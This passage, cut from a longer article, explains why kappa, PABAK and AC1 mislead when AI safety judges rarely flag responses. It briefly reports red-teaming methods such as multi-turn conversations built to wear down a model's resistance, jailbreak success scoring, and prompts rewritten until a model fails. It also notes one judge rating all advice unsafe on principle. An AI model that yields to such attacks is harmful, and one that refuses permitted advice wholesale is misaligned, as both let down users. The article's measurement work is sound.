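| Safety | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
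| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

When the harm is overt, the judges agree well about whether a response is a refusal and fairly well about whether it is safe. They agree no better than chance about whether advice is safe. Much of this disagreement seems to come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice responses unsafe, giving the reason that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges rated most of them safe. Both positions are reasonable, and the instructions did not specify which to take.

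The judges also classified each request as safe, unsafe or "dual-use", meaning it could serve both good and bad purposes. Llama 3.3 labelled 81% of the advice requests safe, whereas Gemma 3 labelled 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use. A tester who turned these labels into flags would get very different results depending on whether they counted "dual-use" as harmful.

The pattern was similar when the researchers translated the responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. (The published figures for French and Farsi advice are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.) In Telugu, the judges' answers on refusal matched 99.2% of the time, but alpha was 0.05. Almost none of the advice responses was a refusal, and *AdversaBench* (2026) also notes that chance-corrected measures can fall very low when one label dominates.

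The most extreme gaps between percent agreement and alpha mostly come from comparing a judge with itself. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways that kept its meaning, and checked whether each judge's verdict changed. On safety, GPT-4o mini as a judge gave matching verdicts 98.9% of the time with an alpha of 0.13, and Command A 98.4% of the time with an alpha of 0.08. These judges called nearly everything safe. When they did flag a response, they seldom flagged its other versions, so their flags depended heavily on wording. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too.

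Shared instructions didn't make the judges agree much more in *PANDAGUARD* either. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 the same prompt and counted an attack as successful only if the judge scored it 10 out of 10. Kappas between the three judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.45. The judges agreed more about sexual content and harassment than about hacking and economic harm, where it is harder to tell education from assistance.

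Safety judges often disagree about partial compliance. *MUSE* used longer conversations designed to wear down a model's resistance, and its main judge labeled full and partial compliance separately. That judge found full compliance in 35% of 290 responses, and full or partial compliance in 69%. WildGuard flagged 59%. The judges disagreed mostly about fiction or role-play that gave the attacker some of what they wanted. Which of the main judge's two totals is correct depends on how much help is considered too much.

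Classifiers built for different purposes agree even less. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four of them on several benchmarks, and most of the pairwise kappas were below 0.20, with a high of 0.38. On one benchmark, the kappa was 0.001 between a classifier based on the Longformer model and Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxic language. Harm and toxicity don't always go together. Polite instructions for making a poison, for example, are harmful but not toxic in Perspective's sense.

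Judges can even agree less often than expected by chance. In the self-published report *Multi-Judge Reliability for Refusal-Axis Safety Classification*, Kadadekar (2026) compared two general language models with ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard on more than 11,000 responses and found kappas between −0.13 and −0.26. He suggests that the general models judged whether the response refused, while the classifiers judged the whole exchange, including the harmful request. A clean refusal of a bomb-making request would then be safe by the first standard and unsafe by the second. This is plausible, but he ran the classifiers with a prompt they were not designed for, which may partly explain the negative values.

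### The same judge, run twice

Some disagreement comes from chance rather than from differing definitions. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so one judge can label the same response differently on different occasions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left the temperature at its default, so some of the inconsistency they found between translations may be this kind of noise.

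Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested whether the judge in aisev, an open-source testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives the same verdict each time it runs. The program did not set a temperature for its judge, so the model provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline responses flipped between pass and fail, and in the worst case the runs split about evenly. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Even when Tamba forced the judge to choose the most likely next word every time, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer let users set the temperature.

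Flips like these can cancel out in a total. Suppose a test has 1,000 responses. The judge always labels 990 of them the same way, but the other ten are borderline, and each has an even chance of being flagged in each run. On average, two runs will disagree on five of the ten, but their totals will differ by fewer than two responses, or less than 0.2 percentage points. The totals will be exactly equal about 18% of the time, but the two runs will flag exactly the same responses only about once in a thousand attempts. A tester who reran the judge and compared totals would probably conclude that it was stable.

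How much this matters depends on how many responses are borderline. Tamba's seven items were selected for being borderline, so they can't show how common such responses are. *VEILED-SH* and *MUSE* suggest that most responses are easy to judge. But in a test where the judge flags only 20 of 1,000 responses, even ten borderline responses would be a large number relative to those flagged.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that judges changed their votes between runs at a temperature of zero, in this case when choosing the safer of two responses. Small numerical differences in the software can be enough to change a vote if the judge rates the two responses almost equally. According to the paper, such a change may be harmless because the responses may be about equally safe. This reasoning applies less well to yes-or-no labels, where a changed vote turns a pass into a reported failure.

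A judge's average scores can remain accurate even when its individual scores vary. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one response rose from 0.07 at a temperature of zero to 1.01 at a temperature of one, but the correlation between its average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

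Repeating and averaging removes only the noise, however. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separated noise from systematic disagreement for two judges, Qwen and Gemma, which were comparing answers for quality rather than safety. Lowering the temperature cut their disagreement on single verdicts from 33% to 25%, but their systematic disagreement, which would remain after any number of repeats, rose from 16% to 25%. Chance accounted for about half of their disagreement at the higher temperature and almost none at the lower one, where each judge gave nearly the same verdict every time.

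## Why can kappa be near zero when two judges agree on nine responses in ten?

Two judges can give the same label to almost every response yet score close to zero on kappa or a similar chance-corrected measure, as happened with the Telugu refusal labels in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study. In 1990, the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of Cohen's kappa. The first is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if one label dominates. The second is that when two pairs of raters have the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher for the pair whose members differ more in how often they use each label.

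### When one label dominates

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate the effect of a dominant label with three pairs of raters, each labelling 100 cases:

| Both say yes | Both say no | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

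The pairs of raters in the top two rows each disagree on 15 cases. Chance alone would produce about 50 disagreements in the top row but only 22 in the middle row, so 15 is a good result in the top row and much less impressive in the middle one. The pair in the bottom row disagrees on 10 cases, slightly more than the 9.5 that chance would produce.

If yes and no are swapped, the bottom row describes two safety judges that each flag five of 100 responses, but never the same one. They agree on the other 90 because both pass them.

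Newman and Kohn, in their textbook chapter *Reliability and Measurement Error*, think a low kappa in such cases only seems paradoxical because people are unsure whether two observers deserve credit for recognizing that a finding is rare, which kappa doesn't include. In one of their examples, emergency physicians and surgical residents examined children for signs of appendicitis. They agreed 89% of the time on whether bowel sounds were present, but the sounds were absent in only about 6% of patients, and kappa was −0.04. They agreed on abdominal tenderness only 65% of the time, but about 60% of patients had it, and kappa was 0.34.

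For safety judges, it seems right to withhold this credit, because the reported rates already show that both judges consider harmful compliance rare.

### When the judges' totals differ

In the usual example of the other paradox, two pairs of raters each agree on 60 cases in 100. The top two rows of this table show those pairs, and the bottom two rows are also from Shankar and Bangdiwala. The cell letters are the same as in the table for judges A and B (both flag, only A flags, only B flags, neither flags).

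| a / b / c / d | First rater's total | Second rater's total | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 15 / 25 / 15 | 60 | 70 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 25 / 35 / 5 / 35 | 60 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 60 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 40 / 35 / 5 / 20 | 75 | 45 | 0.475 | 0.24 |

When two raters match on 60 of 100 items, kappa is 0.13 if they say yes 60 and 70 times, and twice that if they say yes 60 and 30 times. Raters who both lean towards yes match by accident more often than raters who lean in opposite directions, so 60 matches is a better result for the second pair. Warrens (2010), in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa*, proved that kappa is lower for raters with similar numbers of yes answers when raw agreement is fixed.

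Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the two effects in 1993, in a derivation that the online tutorial *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* works through. They defined a prevalence index, which measures how far one label dominates, and a bias index, which measures how far the raters' totals differ:

PI = (a − d) / N

BI = (b − c) / N

Chance agreement is then (1 + PI² − BI²)/2, and putting this into the definition of kappa gives:

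kappa = (2 × raw agreement − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The formula is easier to read when rewritten with the disagreement rate D:

kappa = 1 − 2D / (1 − PI² + BI²)

If D stays the same, a more dominant label raises PI², which shrinks the denominator and lowers kappa. A wider gap between the totals raises BI², which has the opposite effect. When two judges report identical rates, their totals match, so b equals c, BI is zero, and kappa takes the lowest value possible for that raw agreement and prevalence index.

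The textbook pair exaggerates the penalty for matching totals because both indices change. Between the first row and the second, BI² rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and PI² falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The fall in PI² accounts for about half of the rise in kappa. The bottom two rows give a better comparison because PI is 0.20 in both. In those rows, kappa is 0.17 when the totals match and 0.24 when they are 30 apart.

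In safety testing, BI usually has little effect on kappa because it can't be larger than D. Judges A and B, who each flag 100 of 1,000 responses and disagree on 80, have a PI of −0.80 and a kappa of 0.56. If A alone had flagged all 80 disputed responses, with PI unchanged, kappa would rise by less than 0.01. If instead flags and passes were equally common, the same 80 disputes would give a kappa of 0.84. In the retrieval study, LlamaGuard and WildGuard had the reported rates that were furthest apart and also the highest kappa. Their 5.5-point gap doesn't explain the high kappa, since it added less than 0.01.

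Both indices follow from the reported rates alone. PI is the sum of the two rates minus one, and BI is the difference between them. They help a reader understand the conditions under which a kappa was calculated, but they don't show which responses each judge flagged.

### Seven passes on seven cases

*AdversaBench* is a small example with real judges. It tests for task failures rather than harmful compliance, so the common label is "fail" and the rare one is "pass". In it, Khandelwal used a program to rewrite reasoning, instruction-following and tool-use prompts until a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got them wrong. Three larger models then judged whether each response was a failure.

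Two of these judges, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B, each passed 10% of the cases. They agreed on 80% and had a kappa of −0.11. The paper gives the number of cases as 45, but it also says that each judge passed three, and three is 10% of 30, the size of the pilot study. With 30 cases, all the figures fit this table:

| | Qwen3 passes | Qwen3 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS passes** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
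| **GPT-OSS fails** | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| **Total** | 3 | 27 | 30 |

Independent judges with these totals would agree on 82% of cases, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or −0.11. The third judge, Llama 3.3 70B, passed only one case. It agreed with each of the others on 87% of cases, with a kappa of −0.05, which is possible only if neither of them passed that case. The three judges' seven passes were therefore on seven different cases, which matches the seven split cases that the paper reports.

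The negative kappas do not show that these judges oppose one another. Two independent judges who each pass three of 30 cases would share 0.3 passes on average, and none 72% of the time. A single shared pass would have raised the kappa between GPT-OSS and Qwen3 to 0.26. Kappa is also imprecise in so small a sample. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) reports simulations with 30 cases, two raters and a condition that affects 10% of cases. Kappa had a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 0.15 to 0.22, even for raters who correctly cleared at least 95% of the unaffected cases.

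So the data don't show whether the two judges agree as often as chance would predict or less often. But they are evidence against close agreement on passes. If Qwen3 had a two-in-three chance of confirming each of GPT-OSS's three passes, it would confirm none of them only about 4% of the time.

Khandelwal treats the near-zero kappas as a sign of how common failures were, not as proof that the judges are independent. He also thinks that the judges matched mostly because failures were common, rather than because they read the hard cases in the same way. He prefers to report how often the panel split on each kind of task. It split on five instruction-following cases, two tool-use cases and no reasoning cases. (The paper divides these counts by 15 cases per category. If there were really ten, the split rates for instruction-following and tool use would be 50% and 20%, not 33% and 13%.)

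One disputed prompt asked for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. The model wrote several paragraphs, which Qwen3 passed and the other two judges failed. Khandelwal had specified in advance that the answer must keep to three sentences, so Qwen3's pass looks like an error.

### An artefact or a warning?

Many statisticians regard a low kappa under these conditions as an artefact, meaning that it reflects the mix of cases more than the quality of the raters. Thompson and Walter discussed kappa's strong dependence on the true rate in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* as early as 1988. Erdmann and colleagues give the example of a medical test that detects 95% of the people with a disorder and clears 95% of those without it. If 1% of people have the disorder, two runs of this test have a kappa of 0.14, which a common scale calls "poor". The table extends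 their example to two safety judges with the same error rates, assuming that the judges make their mistakes independently:

| True rate of harm | Each judge's reported rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.905 | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 68% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 0.905 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 28% |
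| 1% | 5.9% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 16% |

The judges agree on nine responses in ten in every row, and their ability to recognize harm stays the same. Only the responses change, so the fall in kappa from 0.81 to 0.14 does not mean that the judges have become worse.

But the low kappa in the bottom row still reflects real disagreement about which responses to flag. When one judge flags a response, the other confirms it only 19% of the time, because most of the flags are false alarms and the judges raise their false alarms on different responses. The rarity of harm explains the low kappa without implying that the judges are poor, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a particular flag.

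Treating low kappa as an artefact of rare labels also can't explain why kappa varies so much among equally rare labels. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data using prevalence unadjusted and adjusted kappa* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) compared the diagnosis codes in 4,008 hospital records with trained reviewers' readings of the patients' charts. Lymphoma and blood loss anaemia were about equally rare, and each source recorded them in roughly 1% of patients or fewer. Raw agreement was 99.45% for lymphoma and 98.65% for the anaemia, but kappa was 0.70 for lymphoma and 0.22 for the anaemia. Kappa differed because the two sources mostly identified the same patients as having lymphoma but different patients as having the anaemia.

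Sometimes the cause of such a disagreement is known. The reviewers found obesity in 8.3% of the charts, but hospital coders recorded it for only 1.9% of patients, and kappa was 0.28. Chen and colleagues point out that coders are instructed to leave obesity out, even when the chart mentions it, because it may not affect treatment or length of stay. The coders and the reviewers were following different rules, as two safety judges might if they defined harm differently.

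A low kappa can reflect real disagreement even when a study blames the paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. Agreement on that question was 84% but kappa was 0.04, and Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading and that researchers should use a different statistic. But one evaluator found no community trials, while the others found four and six. The 84% matches the share of trials on which all three agreed, 48 of 57, which leaves nine that at least one evaluator called a community trial. The two who found any therefore had only one in common, so a kappa near zero fairly described the evaluators' agreement on the rare label.

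Zec and colleagues recognize that a label can dominate either because it usually applies or because evaluators are inclined to choose it. For their question about trial design, they thought the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one. A safety judge that overlooks unfamiliar kinds of harm would produce the same pattern, and the low rate of harm it reported would make the tested model look safer than it is.

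### Numbers that help to decide

The most useful addition to a low kappa is the agreement on the rare label, which for safety judges is usually positive agreement. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, provide a good test case. Two examiners decided whether dogs were fit for breeding by looking at each eye, and they rarely answered no:

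| | Left eyes | Right eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes examined | 60 | 58 |
| "No" from each examiner | 2 and 7 | 7 and 6 |
| "No" from both | 1 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 98% |
| Prevalence index | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The prevalence index is high for both eyes, so it cannot by itself explain why kappa is low only for the left eyes. The difference comes from agreement on "no", which the examiners nearly always gave to the same right eyes but hardly ever to the same left eyes.

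Kowalska and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of rarity by rebalancing the left-eye data. They kept the seven disagreements but changed the agreements from 52 yes and one no to 27 yes and 26 no, which raised kappa to 0.77. This shows how kappa changes with the balance of yes and no, but it isn't evidence about the examiners. In the real data, the examiners agreed on only one of the eight eyes that either of them had marked no. In the rebalanced data, they agree on 26 of 33, so the exercise assumes that they can agree on which eyes to mark no, which the low kappa had called into question.

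The individual cell counts are even more useful, and Chen and colleagues recommend publishing all four along with kappa, the rate, and positive and negative agreement. In *AdversaBench*, the counts show that the result depends on six disputed cases. Readers can also use them to work out how much a single label matters. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example with two raters and 100 cases in which changing one label lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens, for instance, when both raters flag the same two cases and one of them then withdraws a flag. A confidence interval also shows how uncertain kappa is. For the left eyes, kappa is only 0.18, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.38.

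A tester can't tell from these figures whether low agreement comes from poor judges or from rare harm. Positive agreement also falls when harm becomes rarer, as the table of equally accurate judges showed. To distinguish the two causes, the tester needs trusted labels for enough harmful responses to measure how many each judge catches, and for enough harmless ones to measure how often each judge wrongly flags them. A random sample may contain very few harmful responses, so the tester will probably have to add some deliberately.

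However, adding them changes kappa. In the hospital records, kappa for heart attacks was 0.71 in the random sample and 0.88 in a sample chosen so that half the patients had the code. Erdmann and colleagues give the example of a chest examination with a kappa of 0.50, which is consistent with a sample in which 10% of patients had the sign. With the same error rates, kappa would be 0.10 in a population where 1% had it. A safety judge can therefore have an excellent kappa on a validation set that is half harmful and a poor one on the test it is used to score, if harmful responses are much rarer there.

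## Do prevalence-adjusted statistics solve the problem?

Researchers who expect a low kappa because one label dominates often report a different statistic, usually PABAK or AC1. Both start from the same raw agreement as kappa but make a smaller allowance for chance, so both are higher when flags are rare. Judges A and B each flag 100 of 1,000 responses, with 60 flagged by both, which gives a kappa of 0.56, a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.90. The higher numbers don't mean the judges agree more about which responses are harmful, since AC1 can be 0.94 even when two judges have no flags in common.

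### PABAK and the fair coin

Kappa, PABAK and AC1 share one formula, (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, always sets it at one half. Vanbelle and colleagues explain this as the agreement of two observers who toss a fair coin for each case. With two labels, and D for the disagreement rate, the formula becomes:

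PABAK = (raw agreement − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × raw agreement − 1 = 1 − 2D

PABAK is named after the prevalence and bias indices. Setting both to zero in the formula kappa = 1 − 2D / (1 − PI² + BI²) leaves 1 − 2D. In the two-by-two table, this keeps the number of disagreements but splits them equally between their two cells, and splits the agreements equally between flags and passes. Judges A and B share 60 flags and 860 passes. PABAK is the kappa they would have if they shared 460 of each. Their positive agreement would then be 0.92 instead of 0.60.

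A coin toss is a poor model of a safety judge, because a judge that tossed coins would flag half of all responses. PABAK also contains no information beyond raw agreement. A paper that prints a raw agreement of 92% and a PABAK of 0.84 has printed one result twice, although the second number looks like a correction of the first. (Statisticians also call it the G index, the free-marginal kappa, or Brennan and Prediger's kappa.)

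With more than two labels, chance agreement in PABAK is one divided by the number of labels. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give in India, states the general formula as (kP − 1)/(k − 1), where P is raw agreement and k is the number of labels. The score therefore depends on how many labels the raters could have used. If A and B had a third label, "unclear", and neither ever chose it, their PABAK would rise from 0.84 to 0.88, while their kappa would stay at 0.56.

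### AC1 and the occasional guess

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 around a different idea of chance. In his account, raters don't guess on every case. They guess only when they are unsure how to classify one, for instance because it doesn't fit the instructions. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study that Gwet co-wrote, give the formula for two labels:

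AC1 = (raw agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

Gwet estimates the probability of a guess as 4π(1 − π), where π is the mean of the two judges' reported rates. This probability is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. Two judges who guess between two labels match half the time, so he halves it to get chance agreement. For A and B, π is 0.10, so the probability of a guess is 0.36 and chance agreement is 0.18. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.90.

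The weak point is the first estimate, of how often a judge guessed. The labels don't show this, so the formula infers it from the reported rates alone. A judge that finds a test hard but passes every response it is unsure about would have a low reported rate, and the formula would count its labels as confident.

When two judges report equal rates, AC1 and kappa are close to mirror images:

kappa = 1 − D / (2π(1 − π))

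AC1 = 1 − D / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

Independent judges would disagree at a rate of 2π(1 − π), but AC1 uses this quantity as the rate at which they would agree by chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) also points out this reversal. As flags become rarer, the quantity shrinks towards zero. Kappa then divides D by a very small number, while AC1 divides D by a number close to one and ends up close to raw agreement.

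AC1's chance term is calculated from how often the raters use each label, but it moves in the opposite direction from kappa's. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) incorrectly describes AC1's chance term as independent of those frequencies, which is true of PABAK's.

Zec and colleagues note that AC1's chance term can't exceed one half. Since PABAK always uses one half, AC1 is never lower than PABAK on the same labels. The two are equal only when the judges agree on every response, in which case both are 1, or when flags and passes are equally common.

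### Two judges with no flags in common

Suppose two judges each flag 30 of 1,000 responses, or 3%, and never flag the same one. They agree on the 940 responses that both pass and disagree on the other 60.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 940/1,000 | 0.94 |
| PABAK | 2 × 0.94 − 1 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | (0.94 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058) | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 1 − 0.060/0.058 | −0.03 |
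| Positive agreement | 0/60 | 0 |

The two judges report the same rate of harmful responses but don't flag any of the same ones, so a developer would get two completely different lists of answers to fix. PABAK and AC1 are still high because the 940 responses that both judges passed count fully towards them.

The scores rise even further as harm gets rarer. If each judge flags 1% of responses and they still never flag the same response, PABAK is 0.96 and AC1 is 0.98.

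Judges can get such scores without reading the responses. Two programs that each flag a random 3% of responses would have an expected kappa of about 0, but a PABAK of about 0.88 and an AC1 of about 0.94. A program that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.89 with judge A, almost as high as the 0.90 between judges A and B.

Holding the disagreement rate fixed shows the pattern most clearly. In each row of this table, the judges report equal rates and disagree on 80 of 1,000 responses:

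| Each judge's rate | Shared flags | Positive agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

From top to bottom, the judges go from sharing nearly all their flags to sharing none. PABAK stays the same and AC1 rises.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet objects that kappa overestimates how often raters agree by chance. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement can range from 0 to 1, depending on the raters' totals, but he argues that it should never exceed one half, the rate at which two people would match if they guessed between two labels. In the 3% example, the estimate is 0.94. If both judges passed those 940 responses because they recognized refusals, it seems odd to attribute all of that agreement to chance.

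Wongpakaran and colleagues compared kappa and AC1 in Thailand, where four pairs of interviewers assessed 67 patients for personality disorders, several of which were rare. Across the four pairs and twelve diagnoses, kappa ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 stayed between 0.75 and 1 and close to raw agreement. They conclude that AC1 is superior and more stable, and suggest that good agreement gives clinicians confidence in their diagnoses.

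But the stability comes partly from tables like the one in the 3% example. In four tables, kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. In each, one interviewer diagnosed the disorder in one patient out of eight or ten, and the other diagnosed it in none. These tables are far too small to show that the interviewers disagree in general. But they contain no diagnosis that both interviewers made, so an AC1 of 0.89 is a poor reason to trust the one patient's diagnosis.

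The statistician Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on the true rate is not a defect. Any correction for chance has to depend on how often raters use each label, because that determines how often they would match by chance. Two judges that each flagged 3% of responses at random would agree on about 94% of them, so 94% raw agreement at that flag rate is no evidence that judges recognize the same harm.

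In 2023 Vach and Gerke compared the two statistics and concluded that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa. They showed that when raw agreement is fixed, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, whereas kappa falls. They also objected that AC1 lacks the main property most people expect of a chance-corrected statistic, which is a value of zero for unrelated raters. The random 3% programs, for example, have an AC1 of 0.94.

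The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. *Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) compared commercial software with radiologists on four conditions in 1,506 chest X-rays. Where the two differed, radiologists reviewed the image again with the software's result visible. Kappa was lowest for fractures, at 0.39, while PABAK and AC1 were lowest for pneumonia. Raw agreement was also lower for pneumonia (82%) than for fractures (86%). But positive agreement, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.55 for pneumonia and 0.45 for fractures, so the software and radiologists were more likely to confirm each other's findings of pneumonia. Pneumonia scored lower on PABAK and AC1 mainly because it was the more common finding and left fewer easy negatives.

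Kromrey and colleagues reported all three statistics and were wary of PABAK. They point out that it removes the effects of prevalence and bias, which were informative in their data. For example, the software reported 2.8 times as many fractures as the radiologists, and a bias-adjusted statistic leaves out this difference. PABAK's balanced table also implies that half of all patients have the condition, which they note is untrue of most diseases.

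Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often a second judge would give a randomly chosen response the same label, assuming most labels aren't guesses. But raw agreement measures this more simply and needs no theory of guessing. When flags are rare, AC1 and PABAK are both close to useless for judging whether a second judge would confirm a flag.

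Some researchers decide in advance which statistics to trust. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' reports of complications after tonsil surgery, calculated both kappa and AC1 but relied on AC1 and raw agreement wherever kappa differed. Under such a rule, a low kappa can never count against the data. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more statistics, which should point in the same direction. In the 3% example they point in opposite directions, and a tester who discards the lower figure loses the useful warning that this conflict provides.

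### Agreement on flags and agreement on passes

Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described kappa's paradoxes in 1990, proposed the simpler remedy of reporting positive and negative agreement separately, so that readers could see how well two raters agreed on each label. PABAK and AC1 did not exist yet, but another adjusted version of kappa did. Cicchetti and Feinstein rejected it, in a passage that Wongpakaran and colleagues quote, because it fixed neither paradox and seemed to make the second one worse.

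*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet et al., 2013) takes up the same proposal. It starts from what clinicians ask, such as whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis. Kappa doesn't measure that, because it compares agreement with a chance level that changes from one group of patients to the next. Positive agreement does, since it gives the probability that a second rater will confirm a positive finding. De Vet and colleagues call separate figures for the two labels the most informative summary of a two-by-two table for clinicians.

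The same applies to a developer who has a list of flagged responses and wants to know how many a second judge would also flag.

Positive agreement can often be worked out even if a paper doesn't report it. The two judges' reported rates and their raw agreement are enough:

positive agreement = 1 − D / (2π)

For judges A and B, this is 1 − 0.08/0.20, or 0.60.

Positive agreement does not correct for chance. If two independent judges each flag a share p of responses, one judge's flag will match the other's with probability p. At a rate of 3%, chance produces a positive agreement of only 0.03, which hardly matters. But some jailbreaks succeed most of the time, and two judges that each flagged 80% of responses at random would reach a positive agreement of 0.80. Negative agreement is then more informative, because chance would produce only 0.20.

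Correcting positive agreement for chance gives Cohen's kappa for any two-by-two table, even when the judges' rates differ, and so does correcting negative agreement. For example, judges A and B have an observed positive agreement of 0.60, and chance would give 0.10. The usual formula gives (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.56, which is their kappa.

Kappa and positive agreement are therefore less opposed than the title of de Vet and colleagues' paper suggests. When flags are rare, two judges would seldom flag the same item by chance, so the two numbers are nearly equal. A low kappa in a safety test then mostly reflects low agreement on the flags. PABAK and AC1 hide this low agreement by giving credit for the items both judges pass.

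### What AI papers report

Several AI papers from 2026 dropped kappa because they expected it to be low. In *RupeeBias*, people checked translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and nearly always found them acceptable. *RupeeBias* calls kappa "uninformative" for such labels and reports only PABAK, which falls in the top band of a well-known verbal scale on all three criteria. The high scores are good evidence that the checkers found most translations acceptable, but they don't show whether the checkers would have rejected the same bad ones.

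In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied whether language-model judges prefer answers that display citations. They also replaced kappa with PABAK and AC1, citing Cicchetti and Feinstein's 1990 paper on the paradoxes, but that paper proposed reporting agreement on each label instead. To check the study's material, two people judged whether the answers in each of 200 pairs were equally correct. Their raw agreement was 92%, with a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92.

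The annotators therefore gave the same label to 184 pairs, 183 of which both called equivalent. At least one annotator thought the other 17 were not clearly equivalent, and they agreed on only one of these. This does little harm to the study, which needed most of the pairs to be equivalent. In a safety test, the 17 would be the possible harmful responses, and such low agreement on them would be alarming.

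Another set in the same study shows that a dominant label doesn't always lower kappa. The annotators labelled 100 pairs in which one answer had weaker support. They agreed on every pair, choosing the better-supported answer in 91, so kappa is 1. The expected collapse in kappa was therefore not a reason to leave kappa out for this set.

*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, reports AC1 and raw agreement for a second annotator's check of earlier quality decisions, most of which were "acceptable". Reporting both is more useful than reporting either alone, because a reader can use them to work out the mean rejection rate. For surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.78. If the annotators simply accepted or rejected each item, they must have rejected about one in eight on average. When one of them rejected an item, the other did so only about a third of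 the time (between a fifth and two fifths, allowing for rounding). The paper describes the decisions as highly reliable across all domains.

#### A pass mark for PABAK

A fixed threshold makes the problem worse, because a judge can pass without finding anything. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a program that plays a witness so that lawyers can practise taking testimony. They had a language model judge whether the simulated witnesses behaved as intended, compared its labels with human annotators' labels, and treated a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement.

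Several of their checks cleared the bar, including three that concerned a cooperative witness. In two of these, a lawyer asks the witness to accept personal blame. One asked whether the witness avoided a full admission, and the other added that the witness must stay in character. The third asked whether the witness began to resist at the right point in a series of five accusing questions. The published figures are enough to reconstruct how many failures the judge and the humans both found:

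| Check | Responses | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Failures both found | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids full admission | 49 | 91.8% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
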